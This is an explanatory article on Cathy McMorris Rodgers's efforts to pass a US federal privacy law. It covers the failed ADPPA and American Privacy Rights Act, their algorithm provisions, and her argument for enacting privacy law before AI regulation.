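# Cathy McMorris Rodgers and the case for a federal privacy law before AI rules

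## The committee and its 2022 privacy bill

Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican, represented eastern Washington State in the US House of Representatives from 2005 to 2025. She became the senior Republican on the House Energy and Commerce Committee in January 2021, while Democrats held the majority, and chaired the committee from January 2023 to January 2025. In both posts she worked on a comprehensive privacy law, meaning one law on how companies in most industries may collect, use, share and store personal data. The United States has no such law, but it has separate federal laws for health records, bank records, credit reports and children's data online, and a growing number of state laws. From 2023 McMorris Rodgers argued that Congress should pass a comprehensive privacy law before it wrote rules for AI.

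The House Energy and Commerce Committee covers consumer protection, communications, health and energy. It also oversees the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that acts against unfair and deceptive business practices. No standing House committee is devoted to AI, so many AI bills go to this one. Its subjects would include bills on chatbots for the public, diagnostic software and electricity for data centers. The chair largely decides which of these bills the committee takes up.

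A bill usually goes first to a subcommittee, whose members amend it and vote on it in a meeting called a markup. The full committee then holds its own markup. If the committee approves the bill, it sends the House the amended text with a written report, and the bill joins a list of measures that the House may debate. The Speaker, the leader of the majority party, decides whether the House will vote on it. The Senate must then pass the same text and the president must sign it, all before the two-year Congress ends. Otherwise the bill expires and its supporters have to start again.

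### Preemption and private lawsuits

Privacy bills in Congress have mostly failed over who makes the rules and who enforces them. The parties are closer on what companies may do with data. Both have backed data minimization, a rule that a company may collect and use only the personal data it needs for a permitted purpose. A flashlight app, for example, could not collect its users' locations, because it does not need them to turn on the light. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022) lists a minimization rule in both a bill by Senator Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, and a draft by House Republicans.

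Preemption is harder. It means federal law displaces state law on the same matter, so a company in Los Angeles could follow the federal rules on deleting personal data and ignore California's. The other hard issue is the private right of action, which lets individuals sue a company that breaks the law without waiting for a government agency to act. For example, a patient could sue a pharmacy app that illegally sold their prescription history.

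Republicans have generally wanted preemption and opposed private suits. A company that sells nationwide would then face one set of rules and avoid class actions, which businesses often settle even when they think the claim is weak. Democrats have generally wanted the reverse. They worry that a federal law could leave Californians with less protection than they have now, and that the FTC is too small to pursue most violations alone. Two of the five proposals that the Congressional Research Service compared show this pattern clearly. Cantwell's Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act allowed private suits and displaced only state laws that gave less protection. The Republican draft, the Control Our Data Act of November 2021, displaced state laws and allowed no private suits.

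The American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) was a compromise between these positions, in which Republicans accepted lawsuits in exchange for Democrats accepting preemption. Its leaders were Frank Pallone, the New Jersey Democrat who then chaired Energy and Commerce; McMorris Rodgers; and Roger Wicker of Mississippi, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee. The law firm Hunton (2022) dates their draft to June 2, 2022. It was called the "Three Corners" draft because they held three of the four top seats on the two committees. On June 21 Pallone introduced the bill in the House as H.R. 8152. The U.S. House of Representatives' *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022) lists McMorris Rodgers, Illinois Democrat Jan Schakowsky and Florida Republican Gus Bilirakis as the other sponsors.

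Cantwell, the fourth of the House and Senate committee leaders, opposed the ADPPA. She and McMorris Rodgers produced only one bill together, the American Privacy Rights Act, which they released in draft in April 2024.

### What the ADPPA required of companies

The bill applied to nonprofits, telephone companies and most businesses, but not to government bodies. Its central rule was data minimization. In the text that the U.S. House of Representatives (2022) printed, a company could collect, use or transfer personal data only as far as was "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide a product the person had requested or to serve one of seventeen listed purposes, which included preventing fraud, authenticating users and carrying out a product recall.

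One item on that list would have let a company use data it had already lawfully collected to develop or improve the product it had collected them for. A music service, for example, could have trained its recommendation system on its customers' listening history. To train a model for an unrelated product, it would have had to rely on another item on the list.

The rules were stricter for sixteen kinds of sensitive data, among them health information, fingerprints, private messages and precise location. In most cases a company needed a person's express consent before passing such data to anyone else. According to the Congressional Research Service, companies also had to disclose what data they collected, why, how long they kept it, and whether it was accessible to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. People could see, correct and delete their data, and could refuse targeted advertising. The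 bill banned targeted advertising to anyone a company knew to be under 17. Data brokers, which trade in data about people they have no dealings with, had to register with the FTC once they passed a certain size, and a person could tell all registered brokers with one request to stop collecting.

The bill placed more duties on larger companies. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), a draft of the committee's report, defines a "large data holder" as a company that had at least $250 million in annual revenue and handled the data of more than five million people or devices, and the sensitive data of more than 200,000. An executive of each large data holder had to certify every year that the company had controls in place to comply. Firms with revenue of $41 million or less were exempt from several duties if they handled few people's data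 and did not make most of their money by transferring data.

### Which state laws it displaced, and who could sue

The preemption clause barred states from adopting or keeping any law "covered by the provisions of this Act". That would have displaced the comprehensive privacy laws of California, Colorado, Connecticut, Utah and Virginia, and stopped other states from passing their own. The clause listed nineteen exceptions. States would have kept their civil rights laws, general consumer protection laws, data breach notices and rules on facial recognition, and Illinois would have kept its Biometric Information Privacy Act. Californians would have kept their right to sue over data breaches, and the state's privacy agency would have gained the power to enforce the federal law. A state rule that required separate studies of algorithms would probably have been preempted, unless a court treated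 it as a civil rights law.

The FTC, state attorneys general and state privacy agencies could all enforce the ADPPA. Individuals could sue too, but with so many conditions that the right was a good deal narrower than it sounds:

- **Delay.** Suits could begin two years after the law took effect, and it took effect 180 days after enactment. (The Congressional Research Service counts the two years from enactment, which is about six months too early.)
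- **Scope.** People could sue over only some sections. The list included discriminatory use of data, the consent rules for sensitive data and the right to delete. It left out the data minimization rule itself.
- **Notice.** A plaintiff first had to notify the FTC and the state attorney general, who had 60 days to decide whether to step in. A company facing a demand for a court order, as opposed to money, also had 45 days to fix the problem.
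- **Arbitration.** Many companies' terms of service send disputes to a private arbitrator. The bill voided such clauses for people under 18 and for claims about physical harm or gender-based violence. For most adults the clauses still held.

A successful plaintiff could recover actual losses and legal fees. The bill set no fixed sum per violation, although the loss from a privacy violation is often hard to put a price on.

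### What it required of algorithms

Section 207 of the bill, "Civil rights and algorithms", was the part closest to an AI law. It applied to any "covered algorithm", a process that uses machine learning or similarly complex techniques to make a decision, or help a person make one, with respect to personal data. The definition included systems that rank posts or choose which advertisements a person sees.

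The section opened by banning companies from using personal data in a way that discriminated by race, color, religion, national origin, sex or disability in access to goods or services. The Congressional Research Service's summary adds sexual orientation, which is not in the bill's list. A company could still use such data to test its own systems for bias or to widen its pool of applicants or customers.

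The bill also required large data holders to carry out a yearly impact assessment of any algorithm posing a "consequential risk of harm". Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the company had to describe how it designed the algorithm, the algorithm's purpose, its input data (including any training data) and its outputs. It had to assess whether the algorithm was necessary and proportionate to its purpose. It also had to describe its steps to guard against harm to minors, unfair barriers to housing, education, jobs, health care, insurance or credit, and unequal effects by race, sex, disability or political party registration.

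The bill separately required developers of any size to conduct a design evaluation. Anyone who knowingly built an algorithm to process personal data "in furtherance of a consequential decision" had to examine its design and training data before deployment, to reduce the same harms. None of the bill's forty definitions covers "consequential decision", although the list of harms suggests the intended meaning.

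The section required companies to send both documents to the FTC within 30 days of finishing them, and to Congress on request. Publishing a summary was optional. The section did not require FTC approval before deployment, and individuals could not sue over a missing or careless assessment, though they could sue over the discrimination itself. So the section would have given regulators a detailed record of how large companies' algorithms worked, but the ban on discrimination would have been the main restraint on those companies.

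The section also had gaps because it was part of a privacy bill. Its rules applied only to "covered data", and the House's definition excluded information that an employer holds on job applicants solely for hiring. On a plain reading, an employer that screened its own applicants with AI fell outside the section, even though employment was on the list of harms. The definition also excluded publicly available information, which included most of the open web, so the text that developers scrape to train language models would have been largely exempt. The section was written for systems that score, sort and target people, which is what most policymakers meant by AI in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

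### The vote, and why the House never took up the bill

The subcommittee approved the ADPPA by voice vote on June 23, 2022. The full committee approved it 53-2 on July 20, with three of the 58 members not voting, according to the official record, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Roll Call Vote #137* (2022). Some accounts give the vote as 50-2. McMorris Rodgers and every other Republican who voted supported the bill. The two opponents, Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán, were California Democrats (Hendrix, 2022). According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, no comprehensive privacy bill had previously come close to a vote by the full House or Senate.

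By then the bill was already in trouble in the Senate. In June, Cantwell had said in The Spokesman-Review's *Sen. Cantwell casts doubt on prospect of major data privacy bill* that it had "major enforcement holes" and was too weak to justify overriding state laws. She added that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader who controlled the Senate's schedule, had ruled out bringing it up. According to Communications Daily (2022), Schumer's office said more softly that he supported a bill on which all four corners agreed, a condition that in practice gave Cantwell a veto.

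The delay, the arbitration clauses and the missing right to sue over data minimization give her complaint some support. She also wanted a broader "duty of loyalty", a general ban on using people's data in ways that injure them. The ADPPA had a title by that name, but it contained the minimization rule and specific prohibitions, not a general ban. The committee vote did not change her position. In remarks relayed by the IAPP (2022), she said the House was taking "a long time to come to reality about what strong enforcement looks like."

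California objected to the bill's preemption of state law. Its attorney general and nine other attorneys general wrote to Congress that the bill set a ceiling on privacy rights when it should have set a floor, and that states needed freedom to respond as technology changed. Californians for Consumer Privacy, in *H.R. 8152, The American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), called the bill a "Trojan horse" that would wipe out rights that almost 9.4 million Californians had voted for in 2020.

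The bill did set a ceiling, since it barred states from adopting stronger laws on the matters it covered. It is less clear whether Californians would have lost protection overall. Supporters thought the federal protections were strong enough to justify that limit, and EPIC's *Move H.R. 8152, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), a letter from 48 civil rights, privacy and consumer groups, urged a quick House vote.

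That letter went to Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco. On September 1, Pelosi praised the committee and credited Democrats with winning consumers the right, for the first time, to seek damages in court for privacy violations. But ACA International (2022), a trade association, also quotes her citing California officials who said the bill did not guarantee the same essential protections as their state's law. The Hill's *Pelosi expresses concern about how bipartisan data privacy bill could hinder California* (2022) noted that she had not dismissed the bill. She promised to work with Pallone on California's concerns, and Pallone said he was still building support. No agreement followed, and Pelosi never scheduled a vote.

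Either objection would probably have been enough to stop the bill. Cantwell's came first and likely made Pelosi's choice easier, because a vote would have meant asking California Democrats to override their own state's law for a bill that could not pass the Senate. The committee filed its report on December 30, 2022. Four days later, the bill died when the Congress ended, and McMorris Rodgers became chair.

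## The 2023 case for privacy law before AI rules

McMorris Rodgers began her time as chair with a series of privacy hearings. The subcommittee on Innovation, Data, and Commerce, which handles consumer protection, held the first on February 1, 2023. The hearing was on economic competition with China, but much of the discussion was about data privacy, according to R Street's *House Subcommittee on Innovation, Data, and Commerce Hearing Overview*. By October the committee had held six privacy hearings.

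McMorris Rodgers wanted to change the ADPPA before bringing it back. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chair Rodgers* records that she told members at the second hearing, on March 1, that they had to "improve on the legislation from last Congress". At a March hearing she warned that parts of the old bill could help lawyers who wanted rules so strict that businesses would break them and could be sued. In June, two people who knew of the redrafting told a reporter that the committee was making the bill friendlier to business. Reopening the provisions on lawsuits was risky because the compromise with Democrats rested on them.

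AI was a small part of the case at this stage. On March 1 she said companies should collect personal information responsibly "so artificial intelligence is developed with our values". At the sixth hearing she asked for a law requiring companies to assess how their algorithms harm children. In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chair Rodgers Opening Remarks at E&C’s Sixth Hearing on Data Privacy*, she also said the FTC should be the world's leading data protection agency, but only "at the direction of Congress". The FTC was then working on its own privacy rules, and she objected to that.

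### The September 2023 remarks

By September many in Congress had turned to AI, and Schumer brought technology executives together for a forum on its risks and benefits. A week later, on September 19, McMorris Rodgers addressed a privacy conference in Washington in taped remarks. She worried that lawmakers would lose sight of data protection, which she called "the foundation for any AI efforts", according to The Record's *Federal privacy legislation is the 'foundation for any AI efforts'*. She added, "It is paramount that we do this before jumping into any AI legislation." The Record places the speech at an IAPP conference, but the IAPP names the event as Forum Global's Data Privacy Conference USA.

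Her spokesman, Sean Kelly, said Schumer's forum had discussed controls and licenses for AI but had not properly covered how companies feed Americans' personal data into AI systems without their knowledge. He added that the data minimization rule she wanted would stop large technology companies from collecting unlimited data for their algorithms. His comments appear in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Data Privacy Law Seen as Needed Precursor to AI Regulation* (2023), which reprints a Roll Call article.

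Several Democrats held a similar view. Suzan DelBene, also of Washington State, had argued in an August op-ed that a privacy law was the first step toward American leadership in AI policy, and she pressed McMorris Rodgers's committee for one on the day of the taped remarks. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado told Roll Call that Cantwell wanted a privacy bill too, "perhaps not this year", because it would underpin trust in AI. Brookings noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also called for privacy legislation at a Senate hearing in May. None of this support settled the questions of preemption and private lawsuits.

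McMorris Rodgers also made the case in a Bloomberg Law op-ed with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican whom Speaker Kevin McCarthy had picked to lead an informal working group on AI. Akin's *House Energy and Commerce Committee Continues Exploration of AI Across Sectors* (2023) summarizes the op-ed as a call for comprehensive privacy legislation to prepare for AI regulation.

### Five hearings on AI

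The committee then held five hearings on AI in two months, four in subcommittees and one, on December 13, before the full committee.

The first hearing, on October 18, was about data. The House had been without a Speaker for 16 days, and a vote to elect one interrupted the session. McMorris Rodgers called data "the lifeblood of artificial intelligence" and a national privacy standard the "first step towards a safe and prosperous AI future", in remarks quoted by Privacy World. There were five witnesses, according to BSA, a software trade group: BSA's chief executive, Victoria Espinel; Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of the Emerson Collective; Amba Kak, who ran the AI Now Institute, a research nonprofit; the actor Clark Gregg, for the union SAG-AFTRA; and Jon Leibowitz, who chaired the FTC from 2009 to 2013. All five wanted a federal privacy law, but they differed over what AI rules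 Congress would also need.

Pallone, by then the committee's senior Democrat, wanted some of the AI rules inside the privacy law. He said the "bedrock" of AI regulation had to be privacy legislation with both data minimization and "algorithmic accountability", which would require companies to check their automated systems for harm. In the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Pallone Stresses Need for Comprehensive, Federal Privacy Legislation* (2023), he pointed to systems that had discriminated against women seeking jobs and people of color seeking housing. On this view, privacy legislation was already partly AI legislation, as the ADPPA had been with its section on algorithms. Schakowsky wanted to add more on AI when the committee revived the bill.

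Kak doubted that Congress needed a separate AI law. The IAPP reported that she thought the ADPPA's protections, combined with regulators' existing powers, would be an adequate baseline against AI harms. She told The Hill that lawmakers were not starting from a "blank slate", and that throwing out years of regulation and starting over would mainly help the largest companies.

In *Why Enacting a Bipartisan Federal Privacy Law Would Lay the Foundation*, Leibowitz (2023) argued for a privacy law first and an AI law later. He said existing law covered only some misuse of AI. For example, the FTC could probably stop a company that had used an AI-generated Tom Hanks to sell a dental plan, but the agency polices commerce, and a deceptive fake video may not count as commerce. He expected a comprehensive AI law to take several years, while a privacy law "should not take that long". He also disclosed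 investments in a privacy technology company and an AI compliance company, both of which could gain from new rules.

He was less strict than McMorris Rodgers about the order. She had said that privacy must come before any AI legislation. He called privacy a "critical first step" but also wrote that Congress "can and should" work on a framework for AI at the same time.

Espinel and Kak disagreed about algorithm impact assessments. Espinel accepted a legal duty to assess high-risk systems but opposed outside audits, because there was no body to accredit auditors and no agreed standard for them to apply. Kak wanted companies to publish the assessments before releasing a system. She did not want developers alone to choose the measures, because she said they would then be "grading their own homework". The ADPPA's self-assessments had been closer to Espinel's position.

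The energy hearing followed a day later. Witnesses included Edward Abbo of the software company C3 AI and Paul Dabbar, a former under secretary of energy. McMorris Rodgers and the subcommittee's chair, Jeff Duncan of South Carolina, had announced it in a joint statement about the power grid, energy costs and emissions, *Chairs Rodgers and Duncan Announce Hearing on Unlocking AI’s Potential* (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2023). The only specific risk they named was cybersecurity, and they did not mention privacy. Pallone repeated his "bedrock" line at the hearing. Other members asked about the electricity that data centers use and how much control people would keep over an automated grid. Duncan told the panel that "we really don't know a lot about this subject," according to Latitude Media.

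On October 30, before the communications hearing on November 14, President Biden issued an executive order on AI. It gave more than 50 federal bodies over 100 tasks, on subjects from safety and civil rights to the government's own use of AI. McMorris Rodgers said she agreed with Biden that the country should start with a privacy law, but she thought the order put "unnecessary and duplicative regulatory burdens" on developers and preferred a "light touch and market-driven approach". Doris Matsui of California, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, defended the order in FedScoop's *House Energy & Commerce chair critiques Biden’s AI executive order*, praising its transparency requirements for developers whose systems could threaten national or economic security.

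The exchange showed that McMorris Rodgers wanted few AI rules, in addition to wanting a privacy law first. Biden also supported a privacy law, but he did not wait for one before acting on AI. Pallone put privacy first too, but he wanted more duties on companies that build and use algorithms.

The November 29 hearing was about health care. The witnesses came from two university medical centers, the hospital company HCA Healthcare and two other health companies. The American Hospital Association (2023) reported that Michael Schlosser of HCA said the company's first uses of AI were mostly meant to cut paperwork. David Newman-Toker, a neurologist at Johns Hopkins, warned that doctors' electronic notes contain many errors, which AI systems could rely on. Before the hearing, McMorris Rodgers and the subcommittee's chair, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, said that companies should not collect, use or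 share identifiable data for AI without consent. In Vote Smart's *Chairs Rodgers and Guthrie Announce Subcommittee Hearing on AI* (2023), they pointed out that current law often does not protect such data.

At the hearing she promoted the privacy bill, and Axios reported that she also feared AI tools built on quality-adjusted life years would leave the most vulnerable patients behind. Some health systems use this measure to decide whether a drug is worth its price. It counts the years a drug adds to a patient's life, weighted by how well the patient feels in them. The ADPPA's ban on disability discrimination might have covered some of these tools, but consent and data minimization would not have helped, because a hospital could obtain every record properly and still use a measure that ranks disabled patients lower.

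The full committee heard from three Biden officials on December 13: Helena Fu of the Energy Department, Saif Khan of the Commerce Department and Micky Tripathi of the health department. A week earlier, the European Union had agreed on its AI Act, a broad law that sets stricter rules for riskier systems. McMorris Rodgers said parts of Biden's order had begun to take the same approach, and that Europe had "over-regulated technological innovation out of existence". Fu spoke about training models on scientific data, running the power grid and controlling nuclear fusion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Daily on Energy*. A consumer privacy law would have little effect on these.

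McMorris Rodgers and Pallone used that hearing to call for a national privacy standard, and six other members from both parties agreed, according to Akin's *House Energy and Commerce Committee Holds First AI Hearing* (2023). But nine days earlier, Axios (2023) had pointed out that the two leaders still had not reintroduced the ADPPA.

### Does the argument show that privacy must come first?

McMorris Rodgers never set out the whole argument in one place. Put together from her speeches and her staff's papers, it runs roughly as follows:

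1. AI systems depend on data, much of it about people.
2. No general federal law governs how companies collect and use that data.
3. One national standard would protect people equally in every state, and would give American developers the certainty they need to compete with China.
4. So Congress should pass a privacy law before it passes AI rules.

The first step is true of many systems, such as those that score borrowers or choose advertisements, but it is less useful for the chatbots that had caught Congress's attention. Republican staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote in *Energy and Commerce Full Committee Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that developers of large models mostly rely on data copied from the internet. Much of that data is publicly available, so the ADPPA would have exempted it. Such a bill would have addressed only part of Kelly's complaint that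 companies feed people's data into AI without their knowledge.

The second step is correct, although federal laws for single sectors and the FTC's general powers already fill part of the gap. By October 2023, 13 states had also passed comprehensive privacy laws.

In the third step, the claim about uniform rules is much better supported than the claim about China. Broad preemption would have made the rules uniform, but whether that would have helped AI developers depends on what the rules were. Quaadman (2023), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that wanted full preemption, warned that limits on collecting data could make it harder to keep AI systems free of discrimination. For instance, a bank that does not know its applicants' race will struggle to check whether its lending model treats them equally. The ADPPA had partly dealt with this problem by letting companies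 use personal data to test for bias.

McMorris Rodgers offered little evidence for the claim about China. She said that a privacy law would help American companies innovate, yet she used Europe as her example of regulation that kills innovation. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation is the best-known comprehensive privacy law in the world, and she had criticized it as too hard on small businesses. So she can't have thought that every comprehensive privacy law would help the United States compete. Her argument applies only to a law that is clear and not too costly, and the parties had not agreed on what that law would be.

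The first three steps, if right, show that a privacy law would help with AI, but they don't establish the fourth step, that a privacy law must come first. The argument also needs a reason why AI rules would fail without one, or why Congress could not work on both.

For some AI rules, there is a reason to pass a privacy law first. If Congress regulated how a company trains a model on its customers' messages before deciding whether the company may keep those messages, it might have to rewrite the rule later. But many of the harms raised at the committee's hearings have little to do with personal data. The Republican staff listed attackers who use AI against energy systems, and hidden flaws in Chinese hardware or software that could allow sabotage. Leibowitz complained of chatbots that confidently state falsehoods. Congress could require security tests for grid software, or labels on AI-generated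 video, without first defining "personal data".

A privacy law would only partly address the voice-cloning scams Pallone raised. A recording of someone's voice can be personal data, but the scammer is already breaking fraud law and is unlikely to obey a privacy law either. Privacy law has the most effect where companies use AI to profile people or make decisions about them, especially if it includes a ban on discrimination like the ADPPA's.

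A better argument for passing a privacy law first is practical, and close to what McMorris Rodgers said in September, when she worried about Congress's attention. Congress has little time for major technology bills, and it had a privacy bill with strong support in her committee but nothing comparable on AI. Dropping a nearly finished bill to start on an unfamiliar subject could easily have left the country with neither law.

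The argument for passing a privacy law first is reasonable if the privacy bill is close to passing, but it probably wasn't in 2023. The committee spent the year redrafting the bill, and no agreement with Cantwell seemed near. The argument is also not a reason for Congress to hold back AI bills that are ready sooner.

### The case against waiting

Obernolte, who had written the 2023 op-ed with McMorris Rodgers, later drew a different lesson from the privacy effort. By February 2025 Congress still had not passed a privacy law, and state after state had passed its own. "We absolutely cannot allow that to happen on AI," he said in Route Fifty's *Lawmaker warns of ‘patchwork’ state AI laws* (2025). States were already passing AI laws in the absence of a federal one, and he wanted Congress to act. On this view, waiting has a drawback that the privacy-first position leaves out, because each year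 without a federal AI law gives states time to pass more laws of their own, which businesses must follow and Congress must later override.

One reply is that Congress did not yet know what AI rules to write. Leibowitz said in 2023, "What is the best approach? I doubt we know that yet." Many members at the health hearing also said they needed more information before the committee could act, according to the AAMC, an association of medical schools and teaching hospitals. This was a fair reason to be cautious in 2023 and to study AI, but Congress could study AI whether or not it had passed a privacy law.

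Supporters of passing a privacy law first have a stronger reply, that skipping it would not avoid the dispute that had stalled it. A federal AI law would have to override state laws to end the patchwork Obernolte feared, so Congress would again have to decide how many to override and who could sue.

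## The American Privacy Rights Act and its failure in 2024

On February 8, 2024, McMorris Rodgers announced that she would not run for re-election, according to Roll Call's *Energy and Commerce Chair Rodgers won't run again* (2024). That left her less than eleven months to pass a privacy law. In a statement quoted in Akin's *Top E&C Republican Announces Retirement* (2024), she said she planned to spend them "plowing the hard ground necessary to legislate on solutions". Retiring freed her from worrying about re-election, but it probably also weakened her, because colleagues had less reason to do favors for a departing chair.

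On April 7, 2024, McMorris Rodgers and Cantwell released a draft of the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA). Cantwell had helped stop the ADPPA two years earlier, so her support removed what had been the main obstacle in the Senate.

### The bargain with Cantwell

McMorris Rodgers gained a preemption clause, much like the ADPPA's, that would have displaced the growing number of comprehensive state privacy laws. The draft exempted small businesses that did not sell their customers' data. It would also have ended the FTC's work on its own privacy rules, which she had objected to in 2023.

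Cantwell gained stronger enforcement in the bill. The Congressional Research Service's *The American Privacy Rights Act* (2024) notes that people could have sued as soon as the law applied, without the ADPPA's two-year wait. Companies could not have forced arbitration in cases involving a minor or a "substantial privacy harm". The FTC would have gotten a new bureau about as large as its existing consumer protection and competition bureaus.

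The two sides compromised on some state laws. The ADPPA would have left Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act in force. The APRA would have displaced it, but people whose fingerprints or face scans a company misused in Illinois could still have recovered the damages that the state law allows. Californians would have kept a similar remedy for data breaches.

The bill that followed in June left an old complaint unresolved. It would have let people sue over the misuse of sensitive data or a company's refusal to delete their records, but still not over violations of the general data minimization rule, which only the FTC and the states could have enforced.

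The draft's rules for companies were close to the ADPPA's on data minimization, targeted advertising, consent for sensitive data and people's rights over their records. Companies could use data to provide what a customer had asked for and for fifteen other purposes, such as market research or defending a legal claim, compared with seventeen in the ADPPA. In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Chairs Rodgers, Cantwell Unveil Historic Draft Comprehensive Data Privacy Legislation*, the two chairs called the draft "the best opportunity we've had in decades" for a national standard.

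### The AI provisions, from April to June

The April draft, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *American Privacy Rights Act of 2024* (2024), went further on AI than the ADPPA had. It kept the ban on using personal data to discriminate, the yearly algorithm impact assessments by large data holders, and the design evaluations by developers, and it added a right to opt out of consequential decisions made by algorithm. The ADPPA had no definition of such a decision; the new draft defined it as a determination or offer that used personal data and affected access to housing, jobs, education, health care, insurance, credit or public places such as hotels.

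The draft required anyone who used an algorithm to make such a decision, or to help a person make one, to give notice and explain how the algorithm contributed. The person affected could then refuse its use. This duty applied to any "entity", which the draft defined to include individuals and companies of every size, so it seems to have covered even the small businesses exempt from the rest of the bill.

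The House Energy and Commerce Committee published a second version of its *American Privacy Rights Act of 2024* (2024) before the subcommittee's markup on May 23. The revision made the AI provisions more detailed and in several ways weaker. It narrowed "covered algorithm" to systems that substantially assist or replace human judgment in a consequential decision, which dropped most systems that rank posts or choose advertisements. People who opted out gained the right to have a human decide, but a company could refuse if that was "demonstrably impracticable" for technical reasons or "prohibitively costly". Small businesses no longer had to offer the opt-out. The right would start up to 90 days after the FTC issued guidance, which the agency had two years to write.

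The May text also changed who would see the impact assessments. A company that did its own assessment would have to send it to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, instead of the FTC. A company that hired an independent auditor would only have to certify that the assessment was done and keep the report for five years. Congress could still ask for the report, but no regulator would receive it automatically. The change gave companies a reason to use outside auditors, but it reduced the public oversight that the assessments were meant to provide.

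The subcommittee approved that text. Four weeks later, on June 20, the committee released a third draft that omitted both AI sections. McMorris Rodgers introduced much the same bill as H.R. 8818 on June 25 with Pallone, Bilirakis and Schakowsky. The same four House members had sponsored the ADPPA.

| | April draft | May text | June draft and H.R. 8818 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on discriminatory use of data | Yes | Yes | No |
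| Algorithm impact assessments | Yearly, sent to the FTC | Yearly and at launch, sent to the Commerce Department unless an outside auditor did them | No |
| Opt-out from consequential decisions by algorithm | Yes, from users of any size | Yes, with a human decision instead, but with exceptions for cost and for small businesses | No |
| Data that stays on a person's own device | Covered | Covered | Exempt |
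| New children's privacy title | No | Yes | Yes |

The exemption in the fourth row first appeared in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's June draft of the *American Privacy Rights Act of 2024* (2024). That draft also narrowed preemption by adding a section that protected state laws on children's online safety, according to Axios' *What's changed in the American Privacy Rights Act* (2024). Under H.R. 8818, states could keep or pass any law that gave children and teenagers more protection than the federal law.

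### How the changes would have affected a rental applicant

Suppose a woman applies for an apartment. The landlord's own software scores her 58 out of 100, based on her application form and the landlord's records of an earlier tenancy, which wrongly show a missed payment. The cutoff is 60, so the landlord rejects her.

Under the April draft, the landlord would have had to tell her that it used the software, how the software affected the decision, and what outcomes were possible. If she objected, the landlord would have had to decide without the software, though the draft did not specify how. She could also have asked for her records and had the missed payment corrected, normally within 30 days. If the software treated applicants differently by race, sex or disability, the landlord would have broken the ban on discriminatory use of data, unless it was an exempt small business. She could not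 have demanded to see an impact assessment, because only a very large landlord or software company would have had to write one, and publishing a summary was optional.

Under H.R. 8818, the *American Privacy Rights Act of 2024* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024), she would have kept the right to see and correct her records. She could probably have obtained the score too, because the bill counted predictions about a person as personal data. But she would have had to know to ask, because the landlord no longer had to tell her that software had scored her. She also could not have refused the software's use. The landlord would have had 45 days to answer, or 30 if it was a large data holder, and could have extended the deadline once, so someone else would probably have been living in the apartment by the time she got an answer. If the landlord was a small business, she would have had none of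 these rights, whereas the April draft would still have given her the notice and the opt-out.

Other laws would have given her some protection. The federal Fair Housing Act bans discrimination in renting, and H.R. 8818 left state civil rights laws in place. If the landlord had bought the score from a tenant-screening company, the Fair Credit Reporting Act would have required the landlord to tell her that the report had counted against her, and she could have disputed errors in it. H.R. 8818 exempted activities that the Fair Credit Reporting Act governs.

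In housing, the deleted ban on discrimination mostly repeated existing law. Losing the notice, the opt-out and the assessments mattered more, because it is hard to prove that software discriminates without knowing that a company used it or how it works. Tech Policy Press' *US Congress Must Restore Fairness Protections to Privacy Bill* similarly argued that anti-discrimination laws for housing, jobs and credit already exist but are poorly enforced.

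### The canceled markup

The full committee planned to mark up H.R. 8818 at 10 a.m. on June 27. Five minutes before the start, as members and the public were walking into the room, a Republican staff member announced that the meeting was canceled. The IAPP, which had a reporter there, wrote that Idaho Republican Russ Fulcher and Anna Eshoo, one of the two members who had voted against the ADPPA, learned of the cancellation at the same time as the audience.

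House Republican leaders had turned against the bill. The evening before, Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise had met the committee's Republicans without McMorris Rodgers. According to a Punchbowl News report relayed by the IAPP, Scalise described what he saw as problems in the bill and said he had tried to influence the drafting but she had not let him. The encyclopedia article *American Privacy Rights Act* refers to reports that the leaders would block the bill whatever the committee did.

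The main Republican objection was to private lawsuits. Akin's *House Lawmakers Pull Comprehensive Privacy Markup* (2024) gives this objection as the reason for the markup's cancellation. Buddy Carter, a Georgia Republican on the committee, said many of his colleagues were wary of the private right of action. He was trying to find a version they could approve, "with the commitment that it is going to be put on the House floor". Without that commitment, Republicans would have been voting to allow lawsuits against businesses in a bill that their own leaders would not bring to a floor vote.

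Business groups objected to the preemption clause. A coalition that included technology lobbies wrote to McMorris Rodgers in June that without full preemption the bill would "add to the privacy patchwork". They had a point, because H.R. 8818 listed sixteen kinds of state law that it would leave in force, and the new exception for children's laws would have let rules for teenagers differ from state to state. The attorneys general of 15 states, however, complained that the bill displaced too much state law.

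Civil rights and privacy groups, many of which had wanted the ADPPA passed, objected to the missing AI sections. Fifty-five organizations asked the committee to postpone the markup and restore those sections, and promised to oppose the bill otherwise. The National Consumer Law Center (2024) called the new text "worse than no bill". In *Lawyers' Committee Opposes New Draft of American Privacy Rights Act*, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law likened a privacy law that ignores discrimination to "a house with no foundation" and pointed out that even the Control Our Data Act, the earlier Republican draft, had banned discrimination.

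The Record's *As backlash mounts, data privacy bill markup is canceled* reports that McMorris Rodgers promised to "continue our pursuit to give Americans privacy rights online". She told Axios that the committee needed to "regroup" and that there had been "a lot of confusion and misrepresentation of what the bill does". Pallone blamed interference in the committee's bipartisan work, praised the committee's willingness to take on large technology companies, and said, "we're not giving up." Neither office had answered The Record's questions about why the AI sections were gone.

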